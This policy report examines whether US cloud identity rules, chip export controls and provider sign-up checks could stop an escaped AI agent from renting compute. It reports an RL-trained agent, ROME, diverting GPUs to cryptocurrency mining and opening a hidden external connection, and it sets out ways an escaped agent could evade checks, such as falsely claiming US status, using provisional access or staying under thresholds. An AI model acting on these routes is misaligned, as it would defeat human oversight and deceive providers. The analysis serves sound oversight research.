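AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 include no newer RepliBench scores. The institute reported this year that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. Models of late 2026 would probably score well above the 2025 results, and the failed identity check is the result that most needs retesting.

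Other researchers have tested agents' ability to copy themselves more than their ability to rent computers. *SOCK* (2025) scores models on five tasks that involve command-line tools and running processes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents copy themselves onto other machines when they are asked to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. An agent that did well on these tests might still be unable to open an account or pay a bill.

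### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

Spore.fun's agents and the automatons rented compute because people had built them to do it, and AISI's models tried because they were instructed to. An escaped agent would have to seek compute without being asked. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

The same month, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described a model that had taken compute for a purpose nobody had assigned. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an agent they trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

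The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they checked the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, and in one case had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to a computer outside the company. It had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

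ROME used GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to its training, so it did not rent any compute. The account of the incident gives no figure for any coins it mined. An identity check on those servers would have correctly identified Alibaba but would not have stopped ROME. The firewall detected the behaviour, and the researchers controlled the machines throughout.

The incident still matters for the rental question because an agent needs money and an outside connection before it can rent anything. ROME tried to get money and obtained an outside connection, both without instructions. The researchers describe both as side effects of the training, and nothing in their account suggests that the agent planned to spend the money or to leave.

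Later models have gone beyond their limits on the open internet too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in a 2026 cyber test taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The most serious case was the attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project, not a purchase of compute.

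## What would the proposed US customer identification rule require, and what became of it?

The rule began as a measure against foreign hackers. A hacker who rents an American server can attack from an American address, and may have moved to another server by the time investigators trace the first one. On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also directed Commerce to propose "special measures" against foreign people and countries linked to such attacks.

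According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog about security regulation, Commerce had 180 days to do this and missed the deadline by two and a half years. The Biden administration kept the order. In September 2021 Commerce asked the public how to carry it out, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Commerce sent a draft rule to the White House for review in August 2023.

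President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023, while that review was still going on. According to the Department of Commerce's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024), the order would also require IaaS providers to keep records when foreigners used their services to train certain large AI models, and to identify the foreign customers of their foreign resellers. Commerce combined the two orders in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024.

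### Which providers and servers the proposal covers

AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule defines a US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider as any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The rule sets no minimum size, so a one-person hosting business would need an identification program just as Amazon would, although each could fit its procedures to its size and risks.

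An IaaS product gives customers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which they can run software of their choice. The definition covers virtual servers that share a machine, whole machines rented to one customer, and free trials. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, a law firm's summary, also lists content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution.

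The identity duty also has no minimum amount of compute, so it is much wider than a rule about advanced chips. An agent that buys model output by the call needs only an ordinary server at $10 to $25 a month, and the company renting out that server would have to identify its foreign customers. The company selling the model output probably would not have to, because its customers only send and receive text and do not run their own software on its machines, so the service does not seem to fit the definition of IaaS.

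US providers would have to ensure that each of their foreign resellers had its own customer identification program. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with a provider in order to rent the service to others. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Without these duties, an AI agent could rent an American server through a foreign reseller that never asks for a name. The rule would not cover a foreign company that rents out its own machines in its own country. How the definitions apply to GPU marketplaces, which rent out other people's machines, depends on how each marketplace works.

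### What a provider would have to collect and verify

Each provider would need a written customer identification program. Banks have the same kind of program, but the details differ.

| | US banks | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in scope | All | Foreign customers, and US customers with a foreign beneficial owner |
| Minimum personal data | Name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth | Name, address, email address, phone number |
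| Payment and connection data | Not in the minimum | Card, account or crypto wallet; IP address and time of each access |
| When to verify | Within a reasonable time after the account opens | Before the account opens, but with room for temporary use |
| Beneficial owners of a company | Anyone who owns 25 percent or more, plus one person in control | Anyone who owns 25 percent or more or has substantial control |
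| How long to keep identifying data | Five years after the account closes | At least two years after the account closes or its last use |

An agent could truthfully supply most of this data, including some that a bank would not accept as identification. It can have a working email address, a crypto wallet, an IP address and perhaps a phone number. It lacks only a legal name and a street address, and it can make those up. The minimum list does not include a passport or taxpayer number that the provider could look up.

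So the barrier would depend on how providers verified customers' identities. A provider could check documents, use other methods such as comparing the customer's answers with a database, or do both. It would choose which documents to accept and how to tell whether they were valid. It would have to keep a copy or description of each document, and record any other method it used and how it resolved any discrepancies.

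The proposal would allow payment in cryptocurrency, since it lists a wallet address among the acceptable payment details, along with a credit card number. Collecting the address would do little to keep an agent out, but it would give investigators a wallet to trace, possibly back to whoever funded it.

### What would happen when an unattended agent signed up

If an escaped AI agent tried to use stablecoins to rent a $10 server from an American host, the host would first have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal sets no fixed test for this, so each provider would write its own procedures, but it would have to use "reasonable due diligence" when someone claimed to be a US person.

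Neither a foreign passport nor a foreign IP address proves that a customer is foreign, because a French citizen in Texas and an American in Paris both count as US persons. An American IP address also proves little, because an agent already running on a server in Virginia would have one.

The agent's best option would therefore be to claim to be American. If the host believed it, the rest of the rule would not apply, so the host would not have to keep the account's records for two years or include the account in its reports on unverified foreign customers.

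This also means that the rule would affect American customers, because a provider would have to collect identifying information from every potential customer and beneficial owner to find out which are foreign. The proposal does not settle how thorough this check has to be. Asking customers to tick a box marked "I am a US citizen" would hardly amount to due diligence, but asking for a photo of a driving licence might. In that case, the outcome would depend on whether the agent could forge a licence, which models failed to do in AISI's 2025 tests.

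The proposal defines a customer as an "individual or entity" that contracts with the provider. An individual is a natural person, and an entity is a corporation, partnership, trust, group or other organisation. An AI agent is none of these, but this creates no difficulty for a delegated agent, because the customer is the person or company whose account it uses. The proposal does not require a human to fill in the form.

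An escaped agent has nobody in that position. Read literally, the definitions mean that it cannot be a customer or hold an "Account", which is a business relationship set up to provide services "to a person". A host that knowingly rented to such an agent could argue that it had no foreign customer to identify. That argument is plausible because Conway Cloud already lets software sign up with only a wallet. Commerce could reasonably reply that a provider has to know who its customers are before it can decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. Still, a final rule could remove the doubt with one sentence requiring every account to have a responsible person or organisation.

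The host usually would not know that an agent was applying. It would see an application in somebody's name and would have to verify that name before opening the account, which is a stricter requirement than the one for banks.

But the proposal would loosen this requirement by letting customers use an account while the provider was still trying to verify their identity. Each program would have to describe the terms of this provisional access, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The text sets no limit on how long it could last. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, one self-copying server became 33 in 25 days, so a month of provisional access could be useful to an agent. It would be much less useful if the provider limited unverified customers to one small server.

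### Would the provider have to refuse the agent?

The program would need procedures for cases in which the provider could not form a "reasonable belief" about who a customer or beneficial owner was. Those procedures "should describe" when to refuse an account, restrict or monitor it, or close it after verification has failed. The provider would set these criteria itself, and the proposal does not directly forbid it to serve a customer it cannot identify.

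Commerce would have ways to push providers to refuse unverified customers. Each provider would have to certify its program every year. In the certification, it would have to state how many foreign customers remained unverified and, for each of their accounts, the opening date, its plan for verifying the customer, and the date it would close the account if the customer remained unverified. Commerce would therefore know if a provider had left unverified accounts open for years. It could also demand a copy of the program within ten days, carry out a compliance assessment and request an audit.

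The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a host that rents out an RTX 4090 at $350 a month, $250,000 is about sixty years' rent. A person who broke the rule wilfully could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Because one small customer brings in so little compared with these penalties, a cautious host would probably refuse anyone whose papers looked wrong, including some people with unusual but genuine ones.

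A refused agent could try again under another name. Providers would have to explain in their annual certification how they kept foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts, but this would help only at the same provider. The proposal generally restricts sharing customer records with third parties, with an exception for sharing threat information with other US providers. A provider that caught a forged licence could therefore warn its US competitors, though it would not have to.

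These steps would do less about an abandoned agent. The rule would not cover the account if the agent's owner is an American person or company with no foreign partners. A foreign owner would already have passed the identity check honestly, and the provider would then have to verify from time to time that the customer's information was still accurate. An email that required an answer might reveal that nobody was there, but the provider could instead compare the name and address with a database and find them unchanged. The proposal would not require proof that a person was still supervising what ran on the server.

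Someone who releases an agent on purpose and rents its first server under their real name leaves a record that investigators can use. They can get past the check by paying a stranger to open the account, because the stranger is a real person with real documents. Using a company would be harder because the provider would have to identify its beneficial owners, and a company run entirely by an agent might have nobody to name. The provider would then follow its procedures for failed verification, as it would with a false passport.

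### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programs

A provider could avoid most of these duties by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would list "red flags", or signs of possible malicious cyber activity, then watch for them and respond. These signs could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim of identity theft. Responses could range from contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying the police.

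The Secretary of Commerce would consult the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence before granting an exemption. The Secretary would consider how well the provider's program detected abuse, how closely the provider supervised its resellers, and whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared data with other companies. The provider would have to update the program as threats changed, and the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

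The exemption has mixed effects for unattended agents. Monitoring continues after sign-up, so it could catch an abandoned agent that starts attacking other computers, which an initial identity check would miss. But the proposal defines malicious activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. An agent that writes blog posts, pays its bills and copies itself onto lawfully rented servers does none of these things, and at an exempt provider it might never have to identify itself.

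The largest clouds have the staff and data to run such a program, so they would be well placed to obtain exemptions. Small hosts would then be more likely to check customers' identities, and an agent looking for a low price would often encounter those checks.

### Special measures and reports on AI training

The special measures would let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a particular foreign country, after finding that they used American servers for malicious cyber activity. A measure could last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply.

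An escaped agent has no nationality and no lasting name, so a ban on a named person would not affect it. The measures could be more useful against a reseller. If a company abroad repeatedly rented American servers to agents that attacked other systems, the Secretary could bar US providers from dealing with that company. But the six-month delay would give the agents plenty of time to find another supplier.

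The proposed rule would separately require US providers to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a transaction with a foreign person had led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology Sectors* (2024) points out that "knowledge" here includes wilful blindness, so a provider that deliberately avoided finding out would still have to report. The report would cover the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the dates of the training run and the customer's security practices.

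Unlike the identity duty, the duty to report training had a technical threshold, although Commerce left the details to later interpretive rules. The definition of a powerful "dual-use" model starts at tens of billions of parameters. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include evading human control through deception, which is the closest the proposal comes to mentioning an escaped agent. But an agent that runs a finished model on a rented server isn't training one, so the provider would have nothing to report.

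### What commenters said about whether it would work

The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a note by another law firm, describes the KYC, monitoring and reporting obligations as significant for both providers and their foreign resellers.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, supported the identity duty. They called it an important step against a pressing security risk, "despite its limitations". But they wanted Commerce to delay monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules.

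The case for waiting is that a foreign developer that disliked the reports could train its model in another country. The same objection applies to the requirement to identify customers, and it is stronger for agents because thousands of companies can rent out a small server, while few can host the training of a very large model. However, Feldgoise and Dohmen were writing about foreign hackers and AI developers, and a record of who rented a server can help an investigation even if the next hacker goes elsewhere.

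The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group of hosting and other internet companies, was more worried about how its members would comply. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked for clear guidance on how to get the abuse-deterrence exemption. The proposed rule is indeed unclear about the exemption. One paragraph allows the Secretary to exempt a provider from everything except the training reports and the enforcement provisions. Another limits the exemption to the identification program and its certifications, and a third adds compliance assessments. None of them sets a standard that a provider could be sure of meeting.

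The coalition also asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' statements about which AI models they were training. This is reasonable for a provider that cannot see what its customers run, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about unattended agents, because an agent that lies about its name would also lie about its purpose.

If the proposed rule's broad definition of IaaS includes proxy services and domain name resolution, companies would have to identify customers who rent no server from them. Those checks would do little to keep an agent from getting a server. A definition limited to services on which a customer can keep a program running would still cover every server an agent needs.

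### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The Department of Commerce has not put the rule into force, and there is no sign that it has formally withdrawn it. The last documented official status is in the department's agenda of August 16, 2024, where it listed the proposal at the "final rule stage", said it was assessing the comments, and planned final action for December 2024. It did not issue a final rule by then.

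President Trump revoked Order 14110 after returning to office in January 2025. This removed the direct basis for the training reports. It also weakened the case for making providers police their foreign resellers, though less clearly, because Commerce's summary of Order 13984 also mentions resellers. The core of the proposal (the duty to verify foreign customers, the exemption and the special measures) comes from Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed and which appears to remain in force.

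The draft's history suggests that Commerce could cut the training reports and still finish the identity rule. The department sent its draft to the White House eleven weeks before Order 14110 existed. Chemical Facility Security News quotes an official agenda entry from late 2023 that describes the rule as carrying out sections of Order 13984 and does not mention AI training. Commerce would have to revise the text, which cites both orders, and it might want new comments after so long.

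Losing the training reports would make almost no difference to unattended agents, because they mostly run models that others have trained. The reseller duty matters more, since without it an agent could rent an American server through a foreign reseller that doesn't check its customers' identities.

There is little evidence that Commerce is working on any of this. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists highlights of the bureau's spring 2025 agenda, and the identity rule is not among them. The list does include a planned proposal on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but that belongs to a program on technology supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries, so it probably covers cloud providers rather than their customers.

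The government then published no new agenda until July 2026, according to *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. For that edition, the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's three most important planned actions, which concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda, does not mention the identity rule among the short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn items. However, the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence.

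The customer identification rule was not among the 173 rules under White House review in late October 2026, according to the official list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The 2024 proposal spent five months in that review before publication. If a final version took as long, it could not appear before spring 2027, even if Commerce had submitted it in November.

The list does include a rule, which the Treasury submitted in September 2026, on the customer due diligence that banks must perform. The government is therefore reconsidering how banks identify the owners of their corporate customers, while the similar requirement for cloud companies has stalled. It is not clear from the rule's title whether the changes would tighten or relax the bank standard.

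The administration's policy of cutting regulation is another obstacle to an identity rule for the whole hosting industry. An executive order requires agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one, and CEI counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026. The administration could still justify the rule on security grounds, since the original order calling for it came from Trump.

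The proposal is dormant and imposes no duties on anyone, so an American host that rents a $10 server to an anonymous customer with a crypto wallet does not violate it.

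## Do the export-control rules of 2026 make providers find out who is renting?

The rules make some providers find out who some of their tenants are. While the 2024 proposed rule was inactive, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its power over chip exports to give data centers similar duties. One rule, in force since January 15, 2026, covers chips sold to China. Another, in force since November 19, covers data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other listed countries. Both are meant for foreign companies and armies, so they apply to an unattended AI agent only by accident.

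### Screening the tenants of chips sold to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, on several conditions. One is that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), describes this as requiring recipients to vet their own customers and end users.

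To apply for a license, the American exporter has to obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to the bureau. The exporter must also list any intended remote customers in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that military users, weapons programs and blacklisted companies will not get access.

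The bureau does not define what counts as a rigorous procedure. A recipient might check every customer's passport, or it might only compare company names with American blacklists, which would not stop an agent.

The rule has no minimum amount of compute, however. Read literally, it requires a Chinese data center that bought H200s under such a license to screen even a customer who rents one chip for an hour. The list of customers is less useful, because the exporter submits it before the chips ship and an agent could sign up afterwards. The rule also covers few buyers. The bureau expected it to add about 100 license applications a year.

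### What the November rule requires

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. But a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them from a data center in a third country.

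The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations to try to close this gap. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to provide certain companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. The companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China.

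The duty continues after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a data center also needs a license if it later starts serving such companies above the threshold, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server. It also covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman does not avoid it.

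Data centers that were already providing this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the bureau may still change the details. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

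The "knowledge" standard pressures providers to ask questions. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A large operator therefore can't protect itself by never asking who owns a customer. The bureau also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. A legal note on Mondaq about the May guidance advises exporters to identify a customer's parent company and headquarters before shipping.

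Chip sellers have their own reasons to pass this pressure on to their customers. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

The rule is also limited to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. An agent renting that chip would face only the checks that the provider has chosen to make.

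### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Most AI chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest result among them. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the result is the same. Under the export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

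The threshold in H100s is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Renting 760 H100s at the median advertised price of $3.92 an hour each would cost about $2.2 million a month. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the threshold.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. The B300's TPP is highest when calculated for 4-bit numbers, on which it performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 54,000, so about 223 of them are enough.

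| What an agent might rent | Total TPP | Share of the threshold | Identical rentals needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen B200s | 576,000 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Eight B300s | 432,000 | 3.6% | 28 |
| Eight H100s | 126,000 | 1.1% | 95 |
| One RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 0.04% | about 2,300 |
| One A100 | 5,000 | 0.04% | about 2,400 |
| Ordinary server, model output by the call | none | none | never |

Even an agent that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own eight B300s would use only about 1/28 of the computing power that the rule treats as significant.

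An agent on one RTX 4090 could make two thousand copies of itself in the same data center and stay below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the rule applies only if the compute goes to a company from a listed country, and an escaped agent has no headquarters or parent company. The rule does cover compute provided "to or for" a company, so whatever a delegated agent rents on behalf of a Chinese company should count towards the threshold.

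A data center with 700 H100s and no links to other sites is too small to cross the threshold, whoever its tenants are. Its operator could rent every chip to anonymous customers without needing a license under section 744.24. Many of the cheap providers that would attract an agent on a budget are probably below the threshold too.

### Which of the rule's demands could affect an agent?

If an agent rented through a company, a provider that followed the rule might ask who owned that company. The provider would only have to find out which country the ultimate parent is based in, whereas a bank has to keep asking until it has the name of a human being. A parent based in Delaware would satisfy the rule, even if the company were a shell that nobody had run for a year. Untraceable owners would be more of a problem, because the provider could not rule out a Chinese parent. But the provider has little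 reason to worry about that unless the customer rents hundreds of chips, and a customer who spends $2 million a month usually already has a contract and a contact person.

The rule also requires some providers to add up each customer's use across different sites. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Operators therefore have to recognise the same customer at several sites and group subsidiaries under their parent. Those records could help to shut down an agent that had copied itself, because an operator that found one copy could look up the others, unless each had signed up under a different false name.

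It is less clear whose use the operator has to add up. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to compute for "an entity" from a listed country and in another to compute for "companies". If the threshold applies to each company separately, no small customer would reach it. If it applies to all such companies together, 95 Chinese customers with one eight-H100 server each would reach it. An operator with many small foreign customers would then have to find out where each was based, including any agent that rented a single server through a company.

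Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up compute. It also suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to serve companies from listed countries on separate compute. An operator that did this would have to sort its customers by headquarters, perhaps when they signed up. An agent would then have to say where its company was based, which would be an obstacle only if the provider checked the answer.

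Providers that have built a form and a screening process for their largest customers might also extend them to everyone, at little extra cost. There is no evidence yet that any has done so, since the rule is only about two weeks old. Providers also have commercial reasons not to, because extra questions drive some customers away and a provider below the threshold gains no legal protection by asking them.

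### The dispute over the rule's reach

The bureau has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The firm reads the November rule as narrowing the position considerably but not abandoning it.

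The rule gets around the old opinion by regulating the chips. Renting out compute still isn't an export in itself, but exporting a chip for use in certain rentals requires a license, and so does changing a chip's use after it has arrived. The bureau can argue that its regulations already treat a new end use within a foreign country as a transfer. A data center operator could reply that it has transferred nothing, because the chip's rack and owner haven't changed. The license requirement for changes of use is the one that matters for identity checks, because it requires an operator to keep track of its tenants for as long as it rents out the chips.

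Morrison Foerster says the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The bureau's May guidance had told genuine data center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using their chips. The firm also considers the scope of the 90-day deadline unsettled.

It is hard to predict how strictly the government will interpret the rule, partly because of its unusual origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that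 happen with one of the bureau's rules.

### Bills that would go further

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the export-control law, alongside exports and transfers, and give the Commerce Department direct power over it. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, from a different location than the item's. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

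The bill contains no compute threshold and no KYC duty, so Commerce would have to write both. It could set a threshold much lower than 12 million TPP and cover chips in the United States as well as abroad. The definition also includes negligent access, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. A provider might then have more reason to check small customers, but it would first have to work out which of them were foreign, as under the 2024 proposed rule.

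The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later step. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

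IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a second proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. Its sponsors were thinking of Chinese customers who rent from American clouds, the case that the November rule seems to leave out. If the final wording is broad enough, providers could also report accounts that no person seems to control, but they would have to notice those accounts first.

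## What do the large clouds check, and does a verified account mean that a person is in charge?

No US law currently requires cloud companies to identify ordinary small customers. The large clouds still ask new customers for personal details because they want to get paid and keep out people with stolen cards.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number, to which it sends a code. According to its sign-up guide, AWS also places a small hold on the card, so the billing address has to match the bank's records. The phone check may fail if the number already belongs to another AWS account. The account usually opens within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, and AWS sometimes emails the customer for more information.

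Microsoft also asks for a phone number and a card, which *Build in the cloud with an Azure account* says it uses to check that account holders are "real people and not bots". It doesn't accept prepaid cards, and its *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* also rules out virtual cards and internet-phone numbers. Google Cloud's *Free cloud features and trial offer* says it asks for a card to verify identity and "distinguish actual people from robots". If a sign-up fails, Google Cloud advises the customer to turn off any VPN or proxy, because its systems examine the network connection and the browser.

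All three companies already try to keep bots from opening accounts, by testing whether the applicant controls a working phone and a card with a matching address. The card matters most because a bank has normally verified its holder, and the cloud company benefits from that check. This is probably one reason for refusing prepaid cards, which people can often buy without giving a name. A delegated agent that signs up with its owner's card and phone would pass, and the account would correctly carry the owner's name.

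None of the three large clouds lists an identity document among its standard sign-up steps, although that is the check that models failed in AISI's 2025 tests. The companies ask for documents when they become suspicious. In *Suspended AWS Account* (2026), a customer on AWS's help forum says AWS suspended their account after they missed a verification request that had gone to their spam folder. The customer then sent a government ID and proof of the payment method, but AWS had not restored the account when they posted.

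The 2024 proposed rule would require the large clouds to collect little information that they don't already have. The larger change is that they would have to verify every foreign customer and every company's beneficial owners, rather than only the accounts that look suspicious.

### Separate approval for GPUs

A new account does not automatically come with access to GPUs. AWS sets quotas, which cap how many virtual processors a customer can run in each region. For interruptible servers, its *Spot Instance quotas* lists a default of zero virtual processors for servers with GPUs and five for standard servers. The Chinese regions' edition of *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the same defaults for full-price servers.

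A customer who wants GPUs has to request a higher quota for each region. An AWS server with eight B200s needs a quota of 192 virtual processors. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* recommends describing the intended use to speed up the request. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, the request starts as pending and can become a support case.

Azure also starts customers at zero for its specialised GPU servers. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Studio* explains that quotas exist because capacity is limited and "to prevent budget overruns due to fraud". Google Cloud explains that its free trial excludes GPUs and that a paying customer needs one quota for each GPU model in each region and another for all GPUs together. The limits can be hard to raise. A customer who wanted a single small GPU to train a Korean speech model reported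 in *Unable to increase GPU quota* that Google's system had automatically refused to raise the limit from zero, even though billing was active.

These limits would slow an escaped agent that had opened an account, and they give the provider a chance to review a customer before renting out expensive hardware. But they are a weak test of identity, because an AI agent can write a plausible description of a research project. AWS and Google also raise quotas as a customer's use grows, so an agent that paid its bills might get a higher limit without anyone asking who was in charge.

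The quotas also don't block the cheapest way to run an agent, which is to buy model output by the call and rent only an ordinary server. Five virtual processors are plenty for that. Google gives every customer in good standing one very small server free each month, with no end date. An agent on that server would still have to pay for model output, but with no bill for the server, its owner could more easily forget it exists.

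### What a provider can see after the account opens

Heim and colleagues also interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what cloud companies know about their customers' work. They sorted the data into five kinds. The last column below applies their findings to unattended agents.

| Kind of data | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? | What it could reveal about an agent |
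|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card, IP address, device | Yes | Much of it | Who opened the account |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly | How much compute the agent uses |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | Whether the machines are probably running AI |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | The same, in more detail |
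| Code and data | No, by design | Does not apply | What the program does and whose instructions it follows |

The first four kinds of data would look the same for an agent whose owner reads its reports every morning and for one whose owner has died. The fifth might show the difference, but providers don't look at customers' code or data without permission, except when they need to in order to keep their machines working or when the law compels them. Companies rely on that when they keep medical records and trade secrets on rented servers, so a provider that read everything to find unattended agents would lose customers.

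Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used the less private data to identify ten types of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that the test conditions were tidier than those in a real data center, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator.

Suppose somebody built an equally accurate detector for unattended agents, which would be much harder. If a provider had 100,000 customers and 50 of them were unattended agents, the detector would catch about 48 of the agents, but it would also wrongly flag about 5,000 other customers. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. The provider could use the alerts to choose which customers to email, but they wouldn't be reliable enough for closing accounts.

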